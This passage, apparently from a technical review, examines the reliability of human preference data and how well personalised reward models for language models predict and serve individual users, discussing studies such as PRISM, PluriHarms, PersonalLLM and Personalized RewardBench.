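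The way a researcher asks a question can affect which option people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people or changing the question can make their choices fit a particular preference model better, though changing the question had significant effects only in some settings. So two groups who receive different instructions could appear to have different preferences.

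### What a repeated question can show

Even a stable preference produces reversals. Ana chooses the shorter reply in the (1, 0) query with probability 0.82. If she answers independently on two occasions, the chance that she gives the same answer both times is

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70.

So she contradicts herself about three times in ten, although her preference hasn't changed. A person who guesses contradicts herself half the time. The table shows how many queries a researcher would have to ask twice to have an 80% chance of telling her apart from a guesser at the 5% level.

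| Reward difference | Choice probability | Same answer twice | Queries to ask twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 53% | About 1,700 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 70% | About 37 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 86% | About 11 |

A single reversal is therefore very weak evidence that a person lacks a stable preference. Repeats are most useful for pairs where the person's fitted weights predict a clear choice. The researcher can average p² + (1 − p)² over the repeated queries and compare the result with the observed rate of agreement. If the observed rate is much lower, the fitted weights are too large or the person's preferences changed between the two occasions. If it is much higher, the person may have remembered their earlier answers, or the model may be missing a feature.

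A model can be right about a person's choices more often than the person repeats them. A model that always predicts Ana will choose the shorter reply is right 82% of the time, while Ana matches her earlier answer only 70% of the time.

An overall rate of agreement also has more than one explanation. People would repeat 68% of their answers if they chose their preferred option with probability 0.80 on every query, or if they had completely fixed preferences on 36% of queries and guessed on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. A more informative check is whether reversals are concentrated on the pairs that the model predicts to be close.

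Repeats should swap the two options' positions. Someone who always clicks the left-hand reply gives the same answer every time if the layout stays the same, and never if the options change sides. A researcher can add this habit to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(the person chooses A) = σ(w · d + b) if A is on the left, and σ(w · d − b) if A is on the right.

If b is 0.5, Ana chooses the shorter reply 88% of the time when it is on the left and 73% when it is on the right, which are log-odds of 2.0 and 1.0. Their average, 1.5, is her weight on shortness, and half their difference, 0.5, is b.

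### Repeated judgements from real people

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had the same people repeat comparisons of chatbot replies. Participants compared two replies to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They chose the reply they would prefer to receive, which avoids the ambiguity of asking which is more "helpful". Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

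Participants preferred the same reply both times in 68% of the comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The overall rate doesn't show that preferences were unstable, because people who chose one reply with a fixed probability of 0.80 would also repeat their choice 68% of the time. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat, so random guessing would have produced a rate below 50%.

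Strong preferences should be easier to repeat than slight ones, but with so few people and comparisons, the gap between them could be due to chance. The researchers still removed the slight preferences from the data for their reward model. For a personal reward model, this could discard useful evidence, because close choices are often the most informative about the size of a person's weights.

People may be more consistent when they judge a more specific property. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again with the replies in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the two ratings never differed by more than one point. The study used different people and a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

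In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a much larger study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used moral choices instead of chatbot replies. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. Over six answers, a person who guessed would depart from it about 34% of the time. This is less than 50% because the usual answer is defined as the one the person gave more often.

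People reversed their answers more often on pairs that their fitted weights predicted to be close. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversals are more than random noise, but a stable Bradley-Terry preference would produce the same pattern.

The models fitted to each session's answers give better evidence of change. The longer the time between two sessions, the less a person's two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sampling error makes any two fitted models disagree, but it doesn't grow with time, so some people's preferences or ways of deciding had probably changed. For the 153 people who were least stable in both their repeated answers and their fitted models, a model trained on one session became less accurate on later queries in three of four tests.

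Other participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, though a developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and keep considered changes of mind.

A related check is to ask for the same judgement in another form. In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked four models after talking to them. The two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues also showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour that they had written two years before, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This agreement is weaker evidence of stability than getting the same answer when asking the question again, because people may agree with whatever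 they are told they said.

### Whether people recognise their own choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people's answers express a stable preference by having 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, they were asked to explain why they had picked the reply shown on the screen. Four times per person, the screen showed the reply they had rejected. They objected in only 9% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Some praised details that appeared only in the reply they had rejected.

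This doesn't mean they would have chosen differently if asked again. They could no longer see both replies, and some may have forgotten the one they picked or been reluctant to object. Some explanations still described the original choice. But the experiment shows that a person's explanation is a poor check on whether they had a settled preference, which is a concern for methods that ask people why they chose a reply.

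A developer who looks only at a reward model's accuracy could also easily miss many unreliable answers. Wu reversed a random share of the answers in a training dataset and tested the resulting models on unchanged data. Reversing 10% of the answers lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. About 16% had to be reversed to halve the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected replies.

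### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had judged, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart.

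| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs judged by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PluriHarms rate overstates unreliability. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs one prompt should get a higher harm rating than the other. In the other three pairs, the prompts had the same meaning, and a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

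The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all the similar pairs. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 60 on average. Yet 44 of the inconsistent cases, which the paper describes in more detail, differ by only 35 on average. The 19.9% and the average difference may therefore describe different sets of pairs.

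In those 44 cases, the same person rated an identical reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these cases as follows.

| Classification | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
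| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political opinion got 63 and 85 |

A measurement artifact here is a rating that suggests confusion or inattention. The 57% covers only cases the researchers selected for having scores at least 15 points apart, so it is not the share of all PRISM answers that are non-attitudes. They also used the content of each exchange to classify it, treating a large change as a non-attitude when the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

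Ratings can also change for reasons that wouldn't affect a repeated comparison query, which keeps the alternative the same. PRISM participants saw several replies at once, so a person with stable preferences might give the same greeting 100 beside worse replies and 50 beside better ones. The PRISM results show that individual scores can be unreliable, but they don't measure how often people would reverse a choice between two replies.

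In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements and doesn't average out.

Strict raters may also look consistent because of how the researchers measured consistency, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to give scores 15 points apart. Majorities can also change by chance when fewer people vote. Removing the same number of annotators at random would show how much of the 18.6% is due to chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. For personal reward models, filtering could remove people whose scores vary more because their views are moderate.

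### Whether a richer noise model is enough

One objection is that better statistical models can already handle these problems. A model can give weights near zero to a person who guesses, a separate value of b to a person who favours the left-hand option, and extra noise to confusing items. If so, researchers don't need to decide which answers are genuine preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are possible, and that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from, but they argue that different causes of inconsistency need different treatment. They recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, treating constructed preferences with caution, and correcting faulty questions. A single noise term can't distinguish an uninformative answer from one that is informative only under a particular wording. They add that standard noise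 models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissive harm ratings.

The point about permissive ratings is less convincing, because strict raters may only look more consistent, and a model can include a systematic bias as well as random noise. The argument about different causes is stronger, mainly because the data may not distinguish them. If the shorter reply is always on the left, no model can separate a taste for short replies from a habit of clicking left. If nobody answers the same question twice, it is hard to tell unstable answers from a stable taste that the features don't capture. Richer models therefore still need data from repeated, swapped and reworded comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small subset of items might be enough to keep the cost down.

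### Estimating attention from choices between two models

Repeats are difficult to arrange when ordinary users supply the answers, for example when a chatbot occasionally shows two replies and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating one reply with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while people who click at random should choose it half the time. The assumption is

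P(the user chooses the stronger model's reply) = ½ + η(μ − ½).

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model's reply, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for guessing to 1 for full attention. For one pair of models in the tests, μ is 0.74, so a user who chooses the stronger model's reply 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5.

With 50 answers, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.29, which is too imprecise to show much about one person. A larger gap between the models reduces the error. If μ is 0.98, the standard error at the same attentiveness falls to 0.13. Cai and Li also use expectation-maximisation to learn how attentiveness varies across all users, then combine this with each user's own answers.

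Choices alone can't determine both η and μ. A fully attentive user (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 and a mostly inattentive user (η = 0.2) with μ = 1 both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons judged by experts.

This assumption can make unusual taste look like carelessness. Suppose most users prefer the stronger model because its replies are longer and more detailed. Ana reads every reply carefully but likes short ones, so she chooses the stronger model only half the time. Her estimated attentiveness is zero, the same as for someone who guesses. If she chose it 30% of the time, the estimate would still be zero, because η can't be negative. A developer who kept only the users with the highest estimates would discard her answers, even though people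 like her would benefit most from a personal reward model.

Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies. Prompts alone wouldn't solve Ana's problem if she disagreed with other users about replies to the same prompt. Cai and Li's main experiments don't test for this mistake either, because all attentive users had the same taste. The experiments simulated 400 users with 50 answers each and used a single reward model to determine every attentive answer. In one test, keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 63% to 67%, so removing guessers can help when everyone else agrees.

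A developer could protect people with unusual tastes by checking whether each user's earlier answers predict their later ones. A weight on shortness would predict Ana's choices, while no set of weights would predict the choices of someone who is guessing.

A few comparisons with an obvious favourite would also help to distinguish inattention from a low response scale. Suppose Ana pays attention to half the queries and guesses on the rest. When one reply is one unit shorter, she chooses it 66% of the time, close to the 68% she would reach with full attention and half her usual response scale. When it is four units shorter, she chooses it only 75% of the time, because she still guesses on half the queries. With full attention and half her usual response scale, she would choose it 95% of the time.

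## How well personalised rewards predict and serve individual people

Even when a person's answers are careful and consistent, a personal reward model may predict their new choices no better than a pooled model does. Or it may predict them better without helping a chatbot write replies the person likes. Most studies test only prediction, because researchers can do this with answers they already have.

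### Measures of success

Accuracy on held-out choices is the share of a person's choices not used to fit the model for which it gives the chosen reply the higher reward. This accuracy is limited because people don't always choose consistently. For Ana, the limit is 82% on queries like (1, 0).

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the personalised reply to another reply. The judge can be the user, an annotator, a language model or even the reward model used to pick the personalised reply. The win rate also depends on the other reply. PReF's 67% win rate was against GPT-4o's standard replies, not replies chosen by a pooled reward model.

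A developer can apply a reward model by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N sampling. Reward-guided decoding instead applies the reward while the language model is writing. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

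log(probability of the token) + λ × (reward of the text so far, including the token),

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose a language model has answered Ana's question and gives a probability of 0.6 to starting another sentence and 0.4 to stopping. If Ana's reward is higher by 1 for stopping, the reply ends there whenever λ is above about 0.41. One language model can serve everybody in this way, but the reward model has to score unfinished replies after learning from complete ones.

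*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for this setting called policy accuracy, where "policy" means the language model that writes the replies. It adds up the token scores in each of two existing replies and checks whether the reply the person chose has the higher total. A reward model can rank the two replies correctly and still fail this test, because the totals also include the language model's own probabilities, which may favour the other reply by more. Policy accuracy only tests existing replies, so even a high value doesn't show what the language model would write.

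### Gains depend on how much people disagree

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. They included an existing reward model without further training, a pooled model, a separate model for each user, VPL, and a language model shown three of the user's past choices. The most accurate method overall, Personalized RM, learns a list of numbers for each user and minimizes

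−α × log P(choice | this user) − (1 − α) × log P(choice | generic user).

The second term makes the model learn what users have in common, and α sets the balance. The table shows accuracy with the largest training sets.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 reward models | 5 paid workers |
| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
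| Pairs on which at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalized RM | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The gain over the pooled model is 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on the Reddit summaries. P-SOUPS gives its simulated users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and uses replies that a language model wrote to suit different combinations of those preferences. The users therefore disagree on almost every pair, so their answers cancel out and the pooled model can do no better than chance.

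People who mostly agree leave much less to gain. Compared with always predicting the majority's choice, perfect knowledge of each person improves average accuracy by

share of pairs that people disagree on × average size of the minority on those pairs.

If two equal groups disagree about everything, perfect personal predictions would be 50 percentage points more accurate than the best shared predictions. If people disagree on a fifth of pairs, and the minority on those pairs averages a quarter of the people, the gain would be 5 points. Each of the Reddit workers agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, so perfect personal predictions could add only 13 to 19 points for any of them. For the P-SOUPS users, they could add 41 to 49 points.

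The gain on Reddit summaries was less than a third of the gain on PersonalLLM, although strong disagreement was more common on the summaries. This counts against Dong and colleagues' explanation that the gain was small because disagreement was low. The likely reason is that PersonalLLM's simulated users are reward models, which always rank the same pair of responses the same way. People don't, so some of the disagreement among the workers who compared the summaries was probably inconsistency, which a personal model can't predict.

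New users' preferences are also easier to learn when their answers are consistent. On PersonalLLM, group preference optimization (GPO), which trains a network to infer preferences from a few examples, reached 83% with 30 answers from a new user. A separate model trained on all of that user's data reached 85%, and the pooled model reached 74%. Reusing the most similar earlier user's reward model gave only 73% to 75%, even with 300 answers to find the match.

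### What the average hides

User 8, one of the eight PersonalLLM users, agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The table shows accuracy for this user and two others.

| Method | Average of all eight users | User 2 | User 7 | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 72% | 82% | 58% | 35% |
| VPL | 72% | 82% | 58% | 35% |
| GPO | 72% | 46% | 49% | 81% |
| Separate model for each user | 81% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
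| Personalized RM | 84% | 83% | 88% | 57% |

The pooled model predicts user 8's preferences correctly only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A separate model raises this user's accuracy by 36 points, more than half of the total improvement across all eight users. The other seven gain about 5 points on average, and two of them lose accuracy. If users like user 8 made up 1% of the population instead of an eighth, the same 36-point gain would add less than 0.4 points to the average.

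GPO and the pooled model have the same average accuracy but do well for different users. Personalized RM has the highest average, but its accuracy for user 8 is close to chance. VPL's accuracy matches the pooled model's to the nearest point for all eight users, as it would if its decoder ignored the code.

An average over real people can hide similar differences. Movva and colleagues' 1.1% gain from personalising the weight on paragraphs may have come mostly from the minority who prefer them. To check this, a researcher can use the training answers to identify people who often disagree with the majority, then measure the gain for that group on held-out answers. This is safer than just looking for the people who gained most, because one person's accuracy on 15 test answers has a standard error of about 12 points.

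### Effects on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also checked whether learning personal preferences damages a reward model's other abilities. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their starting model picked the safer reply in 92% of safety comparisons and the better reply in 84% of reasoning comparisons. They then trained it further on each dataset.

| Further training on | Safety, pooled | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, separate models |
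|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

They conclude that personalisation can harm safety and reasoning, and call the loss a "personalization tax". But the pooled model lost more than the separate models on every dataset, so most of the harm seems to come from the further training. This may be because the new answers reward style and contain few examples about safety. Personal reward models still need to be tested for these losses, since the separate models lost 10 points on safety after training on P-SOUPS. The test covers only how a reward model ranks existing replies, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour could be larger or smaller.

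### Simulated and real users side by side

The next table compares these results with others from earlier sections and from Rezk and colleagues. Where a study tested several personal methods, the table shows the most accurate one, which slightly favours personalisation. For Dong and colleagues, it gives the size of the largest training set instead of the number of answers per user, except in the row for new users.

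| Dataset | Study | Kind of user | Answers per user | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Dong and colleagues | Simulated, opposite tastes | Training set of 50,000 | 49% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | Dong and colleagues | Reward models | Training set of 100,000 | 74% | 88% |
| PersonalLLM, new users | Dong and colleagues | Simulated with reward models | 30 | 74% | 83% |
| UltraFeedback | Barreto and colleagues | Formulas | 30 | 63% | 77% |
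| Reddit summaries | Dong and colleagues | Real workers | Training set of 35,000 | 64% | 68% |
| Reddit summaries | Bose and colleagues | Real workers | 50 | 60% to 64% | 66% to 67% |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | Real participants | About 4 | 61% | 71% |
| PRISM | P-GenRM | Real participants | Limited history | 63% | 65% to 68% |
| PRISM | Rezk and colleagues | Real participants | About 14 | 65% | 63% |
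| Pref-LaMP | Rezk and colleagues | Real researchers' titles | About 49 | 85% | 85% |

Personalisation adds 9 to 37 points for simulated users. For real people, the results range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10, and most of the gains are below 6.

The 10-point gain is LoRe's result on PRISM, which may be unreliable. According to Rezk and colleagues, LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce it because of a problem in preparing the dataset. In their own test, two versions of LoRe scored 57% and 60%, below the pooled model. But this test put LoRe at a disadvantage because they trained a language model with only half a billion parameters as the reward model, whereas Bose and colleagues built LoRe on an existing reward model.

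PReF came closest to the pooled model, at 62.7% against 64.5%, although PRISM's separate conversations suit PReF badly. Rezk and colleagues also report higher figures, 74.3% and 77.9%, but these use only one held-out answer from each of 139 people, while the table uses all the held-out answers.

### Better rewards do not always give better replies

Rezk and colleagues then tested whether accurate reward models also guide a language model well. On a version of the Reddit summaries with two styles of preference, one simple personal method predicted 77% of choices but had a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%. LoRe reached 83% on prediction and 81% on policy accuracy, compared with 74% and about 60% for the pooled model. Personal rewards can therefore guide a language model, at least when people's tastes divide in a simple way.

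Across methods, the two measures were only weakly related. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. These correlations are based on only eight methods, too few to distinguish a weak relationship from a moderate one. Rezk and colleagues point out that VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM even though its reward model was much less accurate than the pooled one. But VPL led by at most 2 points on 139 answers, where the standard error is about 4 points.

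The Pref-LaMP benchmark uses researchers' paper abstracts and titles to test what language models write. The language model reads an abstract and writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the researcher's own. The comparisons used to train the reward models pair the researcher's title with the title of a different paper on a similar topic.

The table shows ranking accuracy on these pairs and ROUGE-1 scores for titles from the smallest and largest language models tested. The last two rows use in-context learning instead of a reward model, with eight of the researcher's past examples included in the language model's prompt.

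| Method | Ranking accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5 billion parameters | ROUGE-1, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | – | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, standard training | 65.6% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 35.1 | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Random past examples | – | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past examples | – | 40.0 | 48.9 |

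Standard LoRe was 19 points less accurate than the pooled model at ranking titles, yet the titles written with the two reward models scored the same. This may be because neither reward had much influence on the text. If so, the half-point gain over the language model alone could come from the decoding procedure, which picks only among the most probable tokens. Running the same procedure with the reward's weight, λ, set to zero would test this.

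The dataset also leaves little room for personal rewards to help. The rejected title belongs to another paper, so a pooled model can often pick the correct title by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author's style. Papers often have several authors, too, so a title may not reflect one person's taste.

Prompting with relevant examples from the user's past work beat the best reward-guided method by about 3 points with the largest language model, but did worse than prompting with no examples with the smallest. Rezk and colleagues recommend this kind of prompting over personal reward models for language models with at least 3 billion parameters. Future studies should include it as a strong baseline, but the gain may not all be personal. Any researcher's examples show what an academic title looks like, and earlier papers on the same topic contain useful technical words.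 Replacing the user's examples with another researcher's papers on the same topic would show how much the person matters.

The result is also about writing rather than predicting choices. In Dong and colleagues' test, an older language model given three relevant past choices predicted the next one no better than chance.

Rezk and colleagues show why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate text it helped generate. The pooled model scored its guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although they were only about half a point better on ROUGE-1 with the largest language model. GenARM, a non-personal reward model designed to score one token at a time, gave its own guided titles a 99.8% win rate even though they were slightly worse. Guided decoding favours text that the reward model scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake.

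Best-of-N sampling has the same weakness. RFM's advantage grew as it chose from more replies, but *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that a version of its personal reward model that used only the last token made worse choices as the number of candidates increased. The full model, which combines information from all the tokens, outperformed this version at every number of candidates. Researchers should therefore test a reward model with as many candidates as it will score in use.

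### A benchmark of personal requirements

A personal reward model can also score well by recognising replies that everyone prefers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by making the two replies in each pair equally good in general. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a list of points that the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash writes one reply that covers these points and one that avoids them.

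Five annotators then rated every reply from 1 to 5. The replies meant to suit the user averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the user's points, depending on the subject area, and the others averaged about 1.5. The gap in general quality was smaller. Helpfulness, for example, averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for the first group and 4.3 to 4.6 for the second. The annotators worked from the written points, and the users who had asked the questions never judged the replies.

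The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly on 72% to 76% of pairs. Ma and colleagues describe this as a failure to capture personal preferences, but the models in the main test had no information about the user, so the result shows how well a model can predict preferences without it. One user's points, for instance, included communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider good advice for a problem at work.

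Style also helped somewhat. Simple classifiers trained on features such as sentence length or common function words were right 61% to 65% of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's list of points, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, so the pairs are easy to judge once the requirements are known.

Working out those requirements from a person's history is harder. Adding the raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model trained to turn the history into a list of likely requirements restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level with no history. A profile helped personal reward models in 12 of 15 tests when they were built on an eight-billion-parameter language model, but in only 5 of 15 when they were built on a three-billion-parameter one.

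Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts the quality of replies chosen or written with a reward model better than two earlier benchmarks do. Its rank correlation with reply quality was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy led to the second-best replies under both methods.

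### When people judge replies personalised to them

The most direct test is to ask people which replies they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged replies to their own past queries, and more personalisation was less popular. They preferred the reply that drew on personal information 43.3% of the time when its prompt called for restraint, 38.7% with an ordinary prompt and 34.6% with one that encouraged heavy personalisation. The remaining answers included "about the same", and the restrained version was still preferred slightly more often than the reply without personal information. The study tested the use of stored facts about a person rather than fitted rewards, but a system with an accurate reward model could also personalise too heavily.

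Other studies found that personalisation helped. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people compared replies from a personalised assistant and an ordinary one in a blind test, and chose the personalised reply as more appropriate 62% of the time. They often cared about the same qualities, such as timing and how much the assistant left to them, but wanted them to different degrees. Pădurean and colleagues had some participants follow their own tastes and others follow an assigned persona. They report that UserAlign outperformed a simpler method with these participants, as it had with simulated users.

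Other people's judgements are a weaker substitute for the user's own. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used conversations from 50 real users but hired annotators to judge the replies. The annotators considered the personalised reply no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges rated the personalised replies much more favourably. Annotators may miss details that would please the user, but they also found mistakes that would annoy anyone. For example, a system might decide that someone "is learning French" because they once asked for a translation.

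The most informative way to test a personal reward model is to compare a reply chosen with the person's own reward to one chosen from the same candidates with a pooled reward. A third reply, chosen with another user's reward, would add a swap test. Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X experiment is close to this design, because each participant talked to a model trained on pooled preferences and one trained with their own preference weights. Kirk and colleagues also asked how much participants would pay for each model, which helps to separate a slight preference from a valuable improvement.

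If people preferred the reply chosen with their own reward to the one chosen with the pooled reward 55% of the time, a researcher would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the 5% level. The preference would also be easy to miss if most pairs contained nearly identical replies, so the researcher should report how often the two rewards lead to different replies.
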